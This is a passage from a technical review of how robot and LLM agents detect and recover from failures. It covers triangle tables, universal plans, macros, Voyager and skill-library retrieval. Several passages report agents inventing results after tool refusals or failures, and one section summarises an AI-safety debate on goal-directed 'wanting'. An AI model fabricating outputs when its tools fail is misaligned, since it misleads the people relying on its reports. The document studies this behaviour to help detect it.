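| Failed call kept, same note in a new user message | 100% |

With the failed call removed, a smaller Llama model stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note used stronger wording that told it not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when Woo and colleagues added a new user message after the failed call. For the other models, the two versions of the note worked about equally well on average, so a builder has to test the format on the model that will use it.

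The notes in these comparisons also told the model what to do, so the results measure its ability to follow a diagnosis rather than make one. In another experiment, software classified the errors itself before adding a note. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with failing tools, this raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second set of tasks.

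The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A program that always had the correct fault type did 17 to 19 points better still, even though it put its advice in the tool's result, where advice had worked less well in earlier tests. This suggests that a correct diagnosis can matter more than where the agent reads it.

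Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six tasks in which a data service refused access, and ran each with two models. Without the added notes, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, although it had no data. With the notes, it made a single request and reported the problem in all 12. The sample is small, but it shows that an agent can invent results even after an explicit refusal.

### Failures the agent cannot describe

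The robot in the hammer example has predicates for its hand, the drawer and the block, but none for a lock. When *pick* fails because the hammer is locked down, all three predicates have the right values. The failure looks like a bad grasp, so the robot tries *pick* again.

An unlocking skill alone wouldn't solve this, because the robot's description of the scene has no information the selector could use to decide when to unlock something.

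The designer could have the robot run the unlocking skill before every *pick*, if doing so is harmless when there is no lock. Deep Space 1's change of thrusters was a similar remedy, since it worked whichever valve was stuck. The agent doesn't have to tell the causes apart to use such a remedy, but the designer has to know about them.

An "unknown" category prevents some wrong diagnoses, but only if every relevant component has one. The power buses in the Deep Space 1 model had no failed mode because the engineers considered such a failure too unlikely and too serious to include. If a bus had failed, Livingstone could only have attributed the readings to failures in other components, such as the switches.

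The category also helps only when something contradicts the agent's expectations. Half a sales table looks normal to an agent that doesn't know how many rows to expect. The agent could first query the database for a row count and compare it with the number of rows that arrive. Woo and colleagues describe a related method by Panthi and Abdelfattah, which adds a note to a tool's result naming the expected property the result violates and the tools available for recovery. This raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Someone still has to specify which properties to expect, or the agent has to learn new predicates.

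### What to look for in the logs

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the same call and gets the same error | It is treating a lasting fault as temporary |
| A skill reports success, but a separate measurement shows no effect | The skill's own test is too weak |
| The same diagnosis returns after its remedy has run | The agent has mistaken a new fault for a familiar one |
| A step is overdue, but no component reports a fault | The failure is in something the agent doesn't monitor |
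| An answer contains a figure that no tool returned and no calculation supports | The agent made it up |

Repeated calls are the easiest of these signs to search for, but searching for them misses many of the invented results. When faults were lasting, Kaynar and colleagues' agents invented a result in 7.0% of runs in which they had repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, and in 20.7% of runs in which they had repeated it at most once. Repetition itself probably explains little of this difference, because a call that returns incomplete data doesn't visibly fail, so agents have no failing call to repeat. After explicit refusals, the rate was 11% to 15% however often the agents tried again.

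A builder who examines only runs with errors will therefore miss silent failures. Checking a sample of apparently successful runs can reveal them, provided the check doesn't depend on the agent's tools or its own report. For example, the builder could count the rows in the original table or look inside the drawer.

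## Choosing the combination: stored responses or search at the time of failure

Once an agent has detected a failure and identified its current state, it has to choose which skills to run. Its designers can choose in advance and store a rule that gives an action for each state, or the agent can search for a sequence of skills when the failure happens. A stored rule is fast, and people can read it beforehand, but it may have no entry for a new failure. Search can handle states nobody considered, but its running time can grow very quickly with the length of the sequence. Many systems combine the two, including one of the first robots to use a planner.

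### A stored plan that the robot can re-enter

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the software for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. A planner called STRIPS found a sequence of actions, and a program called PLANEX carried it out. Replanning after every action would have dealt with many surprises, but STRIPS took 2 to 12 minutes to find a plan of four to seven steps, so PLANEX kept using the old plan for as long as it could.

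For each step, PLANEX needs the facts that the rest of the plan relies on but doesn't bring about itself. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a *kernel*. They store all of a plan's kernels together in a *triangle table*, which records the facts that each action adds and the later actions that use them. The hammer plan *put-down, open, push, pick* has these kernels, listed from the goal backwards:

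| Facts that must be true | What the robot still has to run |
|---|---|
| hammer in hand | nothing |
| hand empty, drawer open, path clear | pick |
| hand empty, drawer open, block in the way | push, pick |
| hand empty, drawer closed, block in the way | open, push, pick |
| hand full, drawer closed, block in the way | put-down, open, push, pick |

Before each action, PLANEX goes down this list and uses the first kernel that is true. If *push* fails to move the block, the third row is still the first true one, so the robot pushes again. If someone takes the block away while the robot is opening the drawer, the second row becomes true and the robot skips *push*, with no rule written for either event.

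However, the table has no row for four of the eight starting states. For example, no row applies if the hand is empty and the path is clear but the drawer is closed, because the plan assumed there would be a block to push. In these four states, PLANEX has to call the planner. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a version in which the planner may aim for any of the kernels instead of only the final goal, which makes the search much shorter. From three of the four states, a single skill takes the robot back to a row of the table, and from the fourth it needs two.

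Fikes works through an example in which the robot must push three boxes together but has a faulty map. The map puts the first box in the wrong place, leaves out an obstacle and shows a closed door as open.

1. The robot sets off for the first box and bumps into the obstacle. It adds the obstacle to its map and repeats the step by another route.
2. The first box isn't where the map shows it. The robot takes a picture and corrects the map, which now shows the first box already next to the second. It skips the step of pushing them together.
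3. On its way to fetch the third box, the robot finds the door closed. No kernel is true, so it calls the planner.
4. The planner finds a five-step route through two other doors, which brings the third box into the right room.
5. The kernel for the last step of the old plan is now true, and the robot pushes the third box against the second.

By 1972, the software could also replace the names of particular boxes and doors in a plan with variables, wherever the plan would still work. In one experiment, the robot had to go through a second room to reach a third and found a box blocking the door between them. PLANEX matched the same plan to different doors and sent the robot through a fourth room instead, without calling the planner. This matching is itself a small search, because PLANEX may have to try several doors and backtrack.

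PLANEX has no way to handle an action that never works. If a lock holds the hammer down, the kernel for *pick* stays true after every failed attempt, so the robot keeps trying *pick* indefinitely. Fikes and colleagues mention this problem but offer no method for dealing with it.

### Storing a response for every state

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed preparing a response to every possible state, so that no disturbance could leave the robot without one. He called this a *universal plan*. His example was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. The rule from the hammer example, which runs the skill for each fault that is present and then runs *pick*, is a small universal plan. It covers all eight starting states, including the four that the triangle table leaves out.

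Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that such plans would usually be far too large. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, which gives 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot makes only one yes-or-no decision in each situation, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible universal plans. A circuit of g logic gates, each with two inputs, can take at most

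16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

forms. Each circuit represents only one plan, so g has to be large enough for the number of circuits to match the number of plans. With 20 sensors, that takes about 31,000 gates, and with 40 sensors about 15 billion. Ginsberg concludes that the size of a universal plan will in general grow exponentially with the number of sensors.

This result is about the typical plan among all possible plans. It allows any response to be right in any situation, so knowing the right response in one situation doesn't help predict the right response in another. Ginsberg thinks real decisions can be nearly that irregular. If the baby keeps moving a block, a person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is. He doesn't object to storing responses to likely failures, or even "vaguely likely" ones, but he expects the agent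 to replan when something less likely happens.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same argument would make vision impossible, because most functions of a large number of pixels also need exponentially large circuits. Vision is possible because images have structure, and he expected everyday activity to have structure too.

Ginsberg had offered a test case, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of lettered blocks, and ran it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its decisions come from a circuit of only 152 gates, and it acts correctly in every arrangement. It works as follows:

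1. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks that too.
3. It moves anything on top of the second block to the table.
4. It adds the second block to the copy, moves the first marker up one block and starts again from step 2.

Blockhead doesn't record where the other blocks are, because the right action doesn't depend on what is on top of the block it needs. The markers also give it a little memory, so it can respond differently to the same view at different stages of the task. Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan doesn't allow for this.

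The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which finds the letters and keeps track of the markers. Chapman's program also read the positions of the blocks directly instead of processing an image. Chapman acknowledges that the task is easy, and *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding some plan for stacking blocks is quite easy and only finding the best plan is NP-hard. Blockhead shows that a huge number of states doesn't by itself require a huge rule, but it doesn't show how many other tasks are like this one. Chapman also accepted that Pengi, an earlier program with the same design that played a video game, was blind to certain kinds of novel situation, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to recover from unanticipated failures.

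Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, took a more moderate position than the one Ginsberg had attacked. He described a universal plan as a cache, which uses more memory to respond faster, and agreed that storing everything and storing nothing are both undesirable. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some. A triangle table is a cache in this sense, since PLANEX can call the planner when the table doesn't cover the situation.

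In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers revised the estimate of plan size, pointing out that sensor readings are not independent, so a plan has to cover only the states that can occur. With w such states, a plan without variables should grow on average as w/log w, which is still enormous. But actual universal plans for stacking N blocks grew only as N³, although the number of states is roughly Nᴺ.

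| Blocks | N³ | Nᴺ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 10²⁶ |

(These are rates of growth, so a real plan's size would be some multiple of the middle column.)

Schoppers attributes the difference to variables that the robot fills in while it is acting. A rule such as "if block x is on top of the block you need, move x to the table" covers every block that x could stand for. He also estimates the saving for other domains. Suppose each action has p preconditions, v of them introduce a new variable, and each variable can stand for b objects. The expected size is then w/log w raised to the power

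1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

With three preconditions, one new variable and seven objects, the power is 1/2, so a plan with a million entries would shrink to about a thousand. With no variables, the power is 1 and the plan stays the same size. Variables therefore help most with failures that differ only in which object is involved. One rule can cover every closed door, but such a rule will help little when a ring has caught on its peg in an unusual way.

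### Why no stored rule works for every problem

Counting arguments leave open whether some cleverer way of storing plans could always keep them small. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, proved that none can, under a standard assumption. (Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, had published an earlier version of this work.) They consider three properties that a designer would want:

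- *Complete*: if the goal is reachable, following the plan leads to it in a finite number of steps.
- *Small*: the plan's size and working memory grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem's description.
- *Fast*: the time needed to choose each action also grows no faster than a polynomial.

No method can give plans with all three properties for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists believe it doesn't.

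The proof uses one set of actions and one goal, and varies only the starting state. Similarly, a robot has the same skills and goal after a failure but is in a new state. In the proof, each starting state represents a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables. Some actions set a variable, others tick off a condition that the variables satisfy, and the goal is to tick off every condition. A plan with all three properties would quickly solve every puzzle of that size, including ones nobody had seen when the plan was made.

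The individual actions are simple, with at most two preconditions each, and they never make a true fact false. Every solution is also fairly short. The problem is hard because the choices interact. Once the agent has set a variable to true, it can't set it to false, so a bad early choice can lead to a dead end several steps later. More preparation doesn't help, because the theorem applies however much computing went into the plan.

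Giving up one of the properties makes the problem easy to solve in principle. A decision tree can store the best action for every state if memory is unlimited. With unlimited time, a small program can instead run a planner in each state and take the first action of the shortest plan.

An agent that replans after every step may never reach its goal if its plans are not the shortest possible. In an example from Jonsson and colleagues, one action would achieve the goal immediately, but the planner first turns off an unrelated switch. It then replans, and the new plan begins by turning the switch back on. The agent repeats these two actions forever, although each plan would work if carried out in full. A robot that replans after every skill therefore needs some guarantee of progress, such as a rule that each new plan must be shorter than what remained of the last one.

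Another option is to choose actions at random. If the agent can always undo its last action, a random walk will eventually reach any reachable goal, and the program is small and chooses each action quickly. But by Jonsson and colleagues' simplest bound, an agent dealing with ten yes-or-no facts must make about 5.4 billion moves before it can conclude with 90% confidence that the goal is out of reach. That is feasible in some simulations but not on a robot.

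These results are compatible because they assume different amounts of structure:

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg's count | Any response may be right in any situation | Most universal plans are exponentially large |
| Chapman's Blockhead | Only a few marked objects matter at any moment | 152 gates are enough to control the stacking of 45 blocks |
| Schoppers's 1994 estimate | One rule applies to many objects | Plans for N blocks grow as N³ |
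| Jonsson and colleagues' theorem | One method must work for every planning problem | Its plans can't all be complete, small and fast |

Korf's macro tables are small for the same kind of reason that Blockhead is: each step depends on only part of the state. A designer who claims that a stored rule is enough therefore has to show that the robot's failures have this kind of structure. Ginsberg complained that Schoppers had assumed this about the problems robots meet without defending it, and the later proofs don't establish whether it is true in kitchens or warehouses.

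### When saved sequences help a search

When a stored rule isn't enough, stored sequences can still shorten the search. Fikes and colleagues' planner could reuse all or part of an earlier plan as a macro in a new one. They tested it on a series of problems, with and without macros from its plans for earlier problems. It had no earlier plans to use on the first problem.

| Problem | Search steps without macros | Search steps with macros | Total time without | Total time with |
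|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 9 | 9 min 42 s | 3 min 54 s |
| 3 | 22 | 14 | 7 min 3 s | 6 min 34 s |
| 4 | 51 | 9 | 14 min 9 s | 4 min 37 s |
| 5 | not solved | 14 | not solved | 9 min 13 s |

A search step here is one node in the planner's search tree. Macros helped a lot when an old plan fitted the new problem well, as in problem 4, where the robot had to push three boxes together and already had a plan for pushing two. They helped little in problem 3. Problem 5 needed an 11-action plan, which the planner could not find without macros.

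However, each macro adds an option to consider at every step. If a robot has ten actions and the shortest solution is 12 actions long, a search that tries every sequence of that length has 10¹², or a trillion, to go through. Adding ten macros of three actions each gives the robot 20 options at each step, but each macro that fits the solution reduces the number of choices by two.

| Macros that fit the solution | Choices needed | Sequences to try |
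|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20⁴ = 160,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 20⁶ = 64 million |
| 2 | 8 | 20⁸ ≈ 26 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion |
| 0 | 12 | 20¹² ≈ 4,100 trillion |

Adding the macros makes the search about six million times smaller if four fit, but about 4,000 times larger if none fits. Planning researchers call this tradeoff the *macro utility problem*. In this example, the macros are worth adding only if at least two fit.

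The planner can easily limit the damage by trying short sequences first. It could check every sequence of up to six choices, including macros, and then go back to the ten basic actions if it finds nothing. The first stage adds about 67 million sequences, less than 0.01% of a trillion. The robot would lose the benefit of macros where only two fit, but it would never be much worse off than without them.

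Good planners try far fewer sequences than this, because they ignore actions that are irrelevant to the goal. Without macros, STRIPS needed only 51 search steps for the hardest problem it solved. But a large library still takes longer to check, and Fikes and colleagues warned that a robot could be "swamped" by its stored plans. Their program deleted any macro that a longer one contained. They also suggested discarding rarely used macros, though they didn't test this. That could be a mistake for recovery, because the robot may need a rarely used sequence when something unusual has gone wrong.

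### Replanning with learned skills

STRIPS relied on handwritten descriptions of actions, and the actions themselves were ordinary programs. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, used the same kind of replanning with skills learned from demonstrations. They ran the experiment with the closed door and the T-shaped block in a two-dimensional simulation, where a barrier divides the space and the robot has to press a button to open the door before it can push the block through.

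Each skill is a neural network that generates the robot's next movements together with a forecast of which predicates will be true as it makes them. The software treats a predicate as true if the network's confidence is above 0.5. It then repeats this loop:

1. An ordinary planner finds a sequence of skills that leads from the current predicates to the goal.
2. The robot runs the first skill, updating the predicates from new observations as it goes.
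3. When the skill's expected effects are true, or the skill stops for another reason, the planner makes a new plan.

The recovery needed very little search, since the new plan consisted of the same two skills as the original. A triangle table for the original plan would have handled the failure without search, because the kernel for opening the door became true again when the door shut. A stored rule to open the door whenever it is closed would also have worked. The experiment shows that a planner can work with learned predicates, but not that recovery requires a planner. Quartey and colleagues illustrate only one such run and don't report how often the method recovers.

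The planner depends on the predicates being right. Quartey and colleagues measured their accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model makes no false detections and misses nothing. Single networks trained on the whole task in this simulated world scored 0.98 to 0.99. Average scores were 0.89 to 0.94 on two more realistic simulated tasks, one in a kitchen and one with a coffee machine. Small errors add up over many predicates, as they do over many hand-offs.

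People also had to choose the predicates and write down what each skill requires and changes. Quartey and colleagues list both as limitations and warn that an incomplete set of predicates makes planning brittle. Their planner would handle the locked hammer no better than PLANEX would.

### Whether recovery needs goal-directed search

An argument in AI safety raises the stakes of this choice. The researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that a system that succeeds at long tasks will almost inevitably behave as though it wants things. By "wanting" he means something observable, that the system keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. If he is right, a library that can recover from anything on a long task would have to come with a selector that behaves in this way. His argument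 has roughly four steps:

1. Long tasks in a large and surprising world run into setbacks that nobody listed.
2. Nobody can store a response to all of them.
3. The system must therefore work out how to get back to its target when a setback happens.
4. A system that does this reliably wants its target, in the observable sense.

There is little dispute about the first step, and the software bug on Deep Space 1 was one such setback.

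Soares defends the second step in an earlier comment in the online discussion *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He says a complete advance plan for a series of biology experiments would be an "enormous decision-tree", with a branch for every way the experiments might turn out. This is close to Ginsberg's argument and has the same gap, because a stored rule doesn't have to list every branch, as the hammer checklist and Blockhead's circuit show.

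Jonsson and colleagues' theorem supports the second step more firmly by showing that some problems have no compact rule that solves them. In these problems the choices interact, so fixing one thing can make it impossible to fix another. It's unclear how many real failures are like that.

Search also can't fix every failure that a stored rule misses. Neither method works for the locked hammer, for example. Search has a clear advantage only when the agent can describe the failure and has the skills to fix it, but the right order of those skills depends on interactions that the stored rule doesn't account for. This happens with the drawer that jams if the robot pushes the block too early.

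The third step is therefore true of some failures, but the search it requires can be small. A planner that aims for any kernel of the old plan only has to get the robot to a state from which the rest of that plan can work. If the library has 11 skills and the return takes at most two of them, there are 11 + 121 = 132 sequences to try, compared with about 285 billion sequences of 11 skills. Livingstone also needed little search to find repairs in its simulated tests. Designers can cap the length of such a search, but the robot will then give up on failures that need a longer detour. Even in Fikes's example, the route round the closed door took five steps.

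*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 study, offers some evidence that AI models that adapt better to change also do better at long tasks. In preliminary results, scores on a simple test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But three other simple tests also had correlations above 0.8, and more capable models tend to score higher on most tests. The results provide little evidence about whether the models succeed by searching or by using learned responses.

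The fourth step drew most of the criticism. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that a system can be good at answering "which action would best achieve X?" without wanting X, because it would answer just as well about Y. People could ask it again each time something unexpected happened. Another participant replied that software that keeps asking such questions and acting on the answers may still behave, as a whole, as though it wants something. Christiano responded that this fits Soares's definition, but that wanting is dangerous because people can't control what the system wants, and here they could change the question.

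The robots in this section support Christiano on this point. STRIPS searched for a plan to reach whatever goal PLANEX gave it, returned the plan and stopped. Another critic in the same discussion describes optimisation as a useful subroutine that needn't be a system's top-level loop, and STRIPS was such a subroutine.

Burridge and colleagues' ping-pong robot makes Soares's definition of wanting look even weaker. The robot brought the ball back towards the goal after each disturbance, so by that definition it wanted the ball there, at least slightly. Yet it used a fixed list of controllers and didn't search. Soares could fairly answer that wanting is a matter of degree, as he does about chess programs, which keep steering towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. A critic pointed out that a chess program does nothing if someone flips the board over. The range of obstacles a system can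 overcome is what matters for safety, and a library with a capped search can overcome only those within reach of its skills and predicates.

The formal results support the claim that stored responses can't be enough for every possible problem. They don't show that recovery on long tasks needs an open-ended search, or that a system able to search must have a lasting goal of its own. The builder of a particular library can measure how much search it needs by checking, for each failure in a simulator, whether the stored rule recovers and, if not, how many skills the shortest way back to the stored plan takes. If one or two skills are nearly always enough, the builder can limit the search to that length and have the robot ask for help with the remaining failures.

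## Storing, finding and combining skills with a language model

Planners and stored rules usually need predicates that people chose beforehand. A language model can instead choose skills by reading descriptions in ordinary English. It might find a skill that helps with a failure no predicate describes, such as a pencil keeping a box from closing. It might also overlook the right skill because the description doesn't mention pencils or boxes. A capable model can sometimes solve the problem without any stored skill, so an experimenter has to run the same model without the library to measure what the library adds.

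### Voyager

Many skill libraries for language models follow a pattern that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, used for an agent that plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools. The agent works in a loop:

1. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as collecting cactus when it is in a desert.
2. A search finds the five stored skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to a rough plan for the task.
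3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call those skills.
4. The agent runs the program and sends any errors or messages from the game back to GPT-4, which corrects the program. In one case GPT-4 had tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and changed it to a wooden axe.
5. A second GPT-4 agent checks whether the task is complete and suggests changes if it isn't.
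6. Once the task is complete, the agent stores the program under a description of what it does. If it is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

New programs can call old ones, so complex skills build up from simple ones. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as other agents. It made its first wooden tool 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager without its skill library. The table gives the average number of rounds each agent took to make its first tool of each kind.

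| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run in three) |

The library made little difference to how quickly agents made the early tools, so nearly all of the 15.3-fold speed-up came from other parts of the system. It may have helped more with the harder tools, but three runs per agent are too few to be sure.

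In another test, the agents started in a new world with empty inventories and attempted four unfamiliar tasks, three times each.

| Task | Rounds without the library | Rounds with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (failed once) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| Compass | 26 | 18 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, but needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds with it. GPT-4 could therefore improvise most of the solutions, and the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library.

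These were new tasks rather than failures, but a library might also reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to recover from a failure. That would matter most where retries are limited. An agent that handles payments, for example, may not get a second attempt, while a Minecraft agent can try 30 versions of a program.

### Agent Skills files

Voyager's skills were programs, but many current agents use Agent Skills, a format from the AI company Anthropic in which a skill is mainly a text document. The document covers when the skill applies, what procedure to follow and which tools the agent may use (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *SKILL-USE*). Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and other systems now use skills of this kind. Public collections have grown quickly. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites an analysis that found 2,179 listed skills on 16 January 2026 and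 40,285 on 5 February.

At first, the model's input contains only each skill's name and a short description. The model opens the full file if it judges the skill relevant, which keeps long instructions out of its input until it needs them. Voyager's search gave GPT-4 skills for every task, but an agent with Agent Skills has to decide whether to open one, often partway through a task.

A skill's description acts as a starting set written in English, and whoever wrote it probably had an ordinary task in mind. Suppose a skill for lifting long thin objects is described as "tidies pens on a desk". The skill could remove the pencil from the box, but an agent that has noticed only that the lid won't close has little reason to open the skill's file.

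### What happens as the library grows

Even if every skill in a library is useful, adding more can make each one harder to find. Li (January 2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model received a request and a list of 5 to 200 skills, and had to name the one skill that matched, but didn't have to carry out the request.

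Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)ᵞ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a very small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. The fitted value of κ was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. This decline is more gradual than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy is stable up to a threshold and drops sharply beyond it.

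Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Li then added skills whose descriptions resembled those of the originals but whose functions differed, such as computing an average instead of a sum. Adding one similar skill for each original lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63.

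Every request in this experiment had one clearly correct skill. A rare failure may not clearly match any skill's description, so the model would probably do worse.

In August 2026, Han and colleagues tested eight newer models on 177 tasks with real files and tools. The models had to carry out the tasks, but they could do so without opening a skill. When the researchers increased the library from 1 skill to 10, the models, especially the weaker ones, used the right skill less often. Going from 10 skills to 30 made little further difference. Most failures were runs in which the model called no skill, and it called a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs.

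How often a model opened the relevant skill also depended on the harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened it in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. GPT-5.5 did so in 97% of runs in both.

Opening a skill did not always help. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which a model had opened the relevant skill and compared each with a run by the same model on the same task with no library. Models completed more of the task than they did without the library when they followed the skill closely, but less when they followed it only partly. Han and colleagues suggest that a model can commit to a skill's tools or format and then not complete the procedure. Some of the difference may also arise because a run that goes wrong for any reason is likely to include fewer of the prescribed steps.

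This is a particular risk in a rare failure, when the best available skill may fit only loosely. An agent that follows half of it could end up worse off than one that improvises.

Liu and colleagues tested much larger libraries in October 2026. They gave three open models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) 82 tasks, always with the relevant skills installed, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The share of relevant skills that the agents opened fell from 73.6% with no irrelevant skills to 27.4% with 1,000. With 1,000, the agents opened no skills in about half of all runs. But when the same models had to choose skills from the full list without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones.

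The success rate fell less than the rate of skill use. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts worked. The models solved 29% of tasks with no skills, 52% with only the relevant skills installed, and 39% with 1,000 irrelevant skills added. The gain from the library therefore shrank from about 22 percentage points to 9.

With a strong model, this problem can barely affect the success rate. On a subset of 37 tasks, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81% to 31%, but its success rate fell only from 65% to 62%. A builder who looks only at success rates could miss that the agent no longer opens most of the relevant skills, until it meets a failure that the model can't solve by improvising.

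The text describing the irrelevant skills caused more of the problem than the length of the list. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills with meaningless text of about the same length. The agents then opened 64% of the relevant skills instead of 19%. Replacing only the descriptions raised that share almost as much.

### Why the studies disagree

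| Study | What the model had to do | Skills in the library | Result | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Name one skill | 5 to 200 | Accuracy fell from over 90% to about 20% | Wrong skill |
| Han and colleagues | Complete the task | 1 to 30 | Fell by 10 skills, then changed little | No skill |
| Liu and colleagues | Complete the task | Relevant skills plus 0 to 1,000 | Share opened fell from 74% to 27% | No skill |
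| Liu and colleagues | Only choose skills | Relevant skills plus 1,000 | Still chose 74% | Not comparable |

Much of the disagreement about errors comes from differences in the models' instructions. Li's models had to answer with a skill's identifier, so a model that was unsure had to guess. The models in the other two studies could carry on without a skill, and mostly did. *Skill++* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested a system that always selects some skills, and most errors occurred because the system chose a similar skill instead of the right one or filled the available places with generic and redundant skills.

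Differences between the experiments may explain why choosing among 200 skills was harder in Li's than choosing among more than 1,000 in Liu and colleagues'. Li's full set of 200 contained five skills from each of 40 narrow categories, so every skill was similar to several others. Liu and colleagues drew their irrelevant skills at random from a public collection and made sure that none duplicated a relevant one. They also used newer models and allowed them to pick up to five skills instead of one.

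Han and colleagues' results were flat between 10 and 30 skills, which is compatible with the decline Liu and colleagues found over a wider range. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 10 irrelevant skills caused a loss of only about 6 percentage points, but 100 caused a loss of 21 points and 1,000 a loss of 46.

Probably no library size is safe for every agent. In *SkillAligner* (2026), success did not rise or fall steadily as the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills. In *CaSKG* (2026), one model did best with 500 skills and another with 1,000. A builder has to measure the effect of library size with the model, harness and skill descriptions the agent will use.

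### Making a large library easier to use

One remedy is to organise the skills in a hierarchy, so that the model narrows its options in stages. With Li's 200 skills, it would choose one of 8 fields, then one of 5 categories within that field, then one of 5 skills within that category. If the model made each choice correctly 95% of the time, it would find the right skill 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. Li's initial results support this approach. But an unusual failure may not belong clearly to any category, and the model cannot reach the right skill after a wrong first choice.

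Another remedy is to choose the skills in a separate step. Liu and colleagues had a language model read the task and the skill descriptions, select up to five skills, and pass only those to the agent doing the task.

| Model | No skills | Relevant skills only | 1,000 irrelevant skills added | 1,000 added, separate selection step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 26.8% | 57.3% | 42.7% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 53.7% |
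| MiniMax M2.5 | 26.8% | 45.1% | 29.3% | 42.7% |

The separate step reversed nearly all of the drop in success. It also cut the total text that the models processed by almost three quarters, because the agent no longer had to keep 1,000 descriptions in its context for the whole task. Telling the agent to plan its use of skills before starting work helped less.

However, the selection happened only once, before the task began and before anyone knew what would go wrong. An agent should probably repeat it after a failure, using a description of the new situation. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the selection typically took about 19 seconds, which is acceptable for office work but too slow for a robot that is dropping a glass.

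To search libraries with 10,000 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues had a model write several queries about different parts of the task, then choose from the candidates the search returned. The candidates included all the relevant skills for 86% of tasks, compared with 78% when the search used a single query. The same method might help with a rare failure. An agent could search separately for the symptom ("lid will not close"), the suspected cause ("object across the rim") and the effect it needs ("clear an opening"), which could turn up a skill whose description matches any of the three.

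Giving the model the full text of every skill isn't a good alternative. Han and colleagues found that models were more likely to use the relevant skill when shown the whole document. But in *SkillAlign* (2026), an agent with 1,000 skills scored 47.9 on simulated household tasks when given the skills' full text and 72.1 when given compressed versions.

Descriptions can also be made more precise. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, give each skill a typed contract with five parts. For opening a drawer, they might be:

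- a precondition, such as an empty hand;
- the operation itself;
- the result, an open drawer;
- a check on the result, such as whether the gripper fits inside;
- known ways to fail, such as a drawer that opens only a few centimetres.

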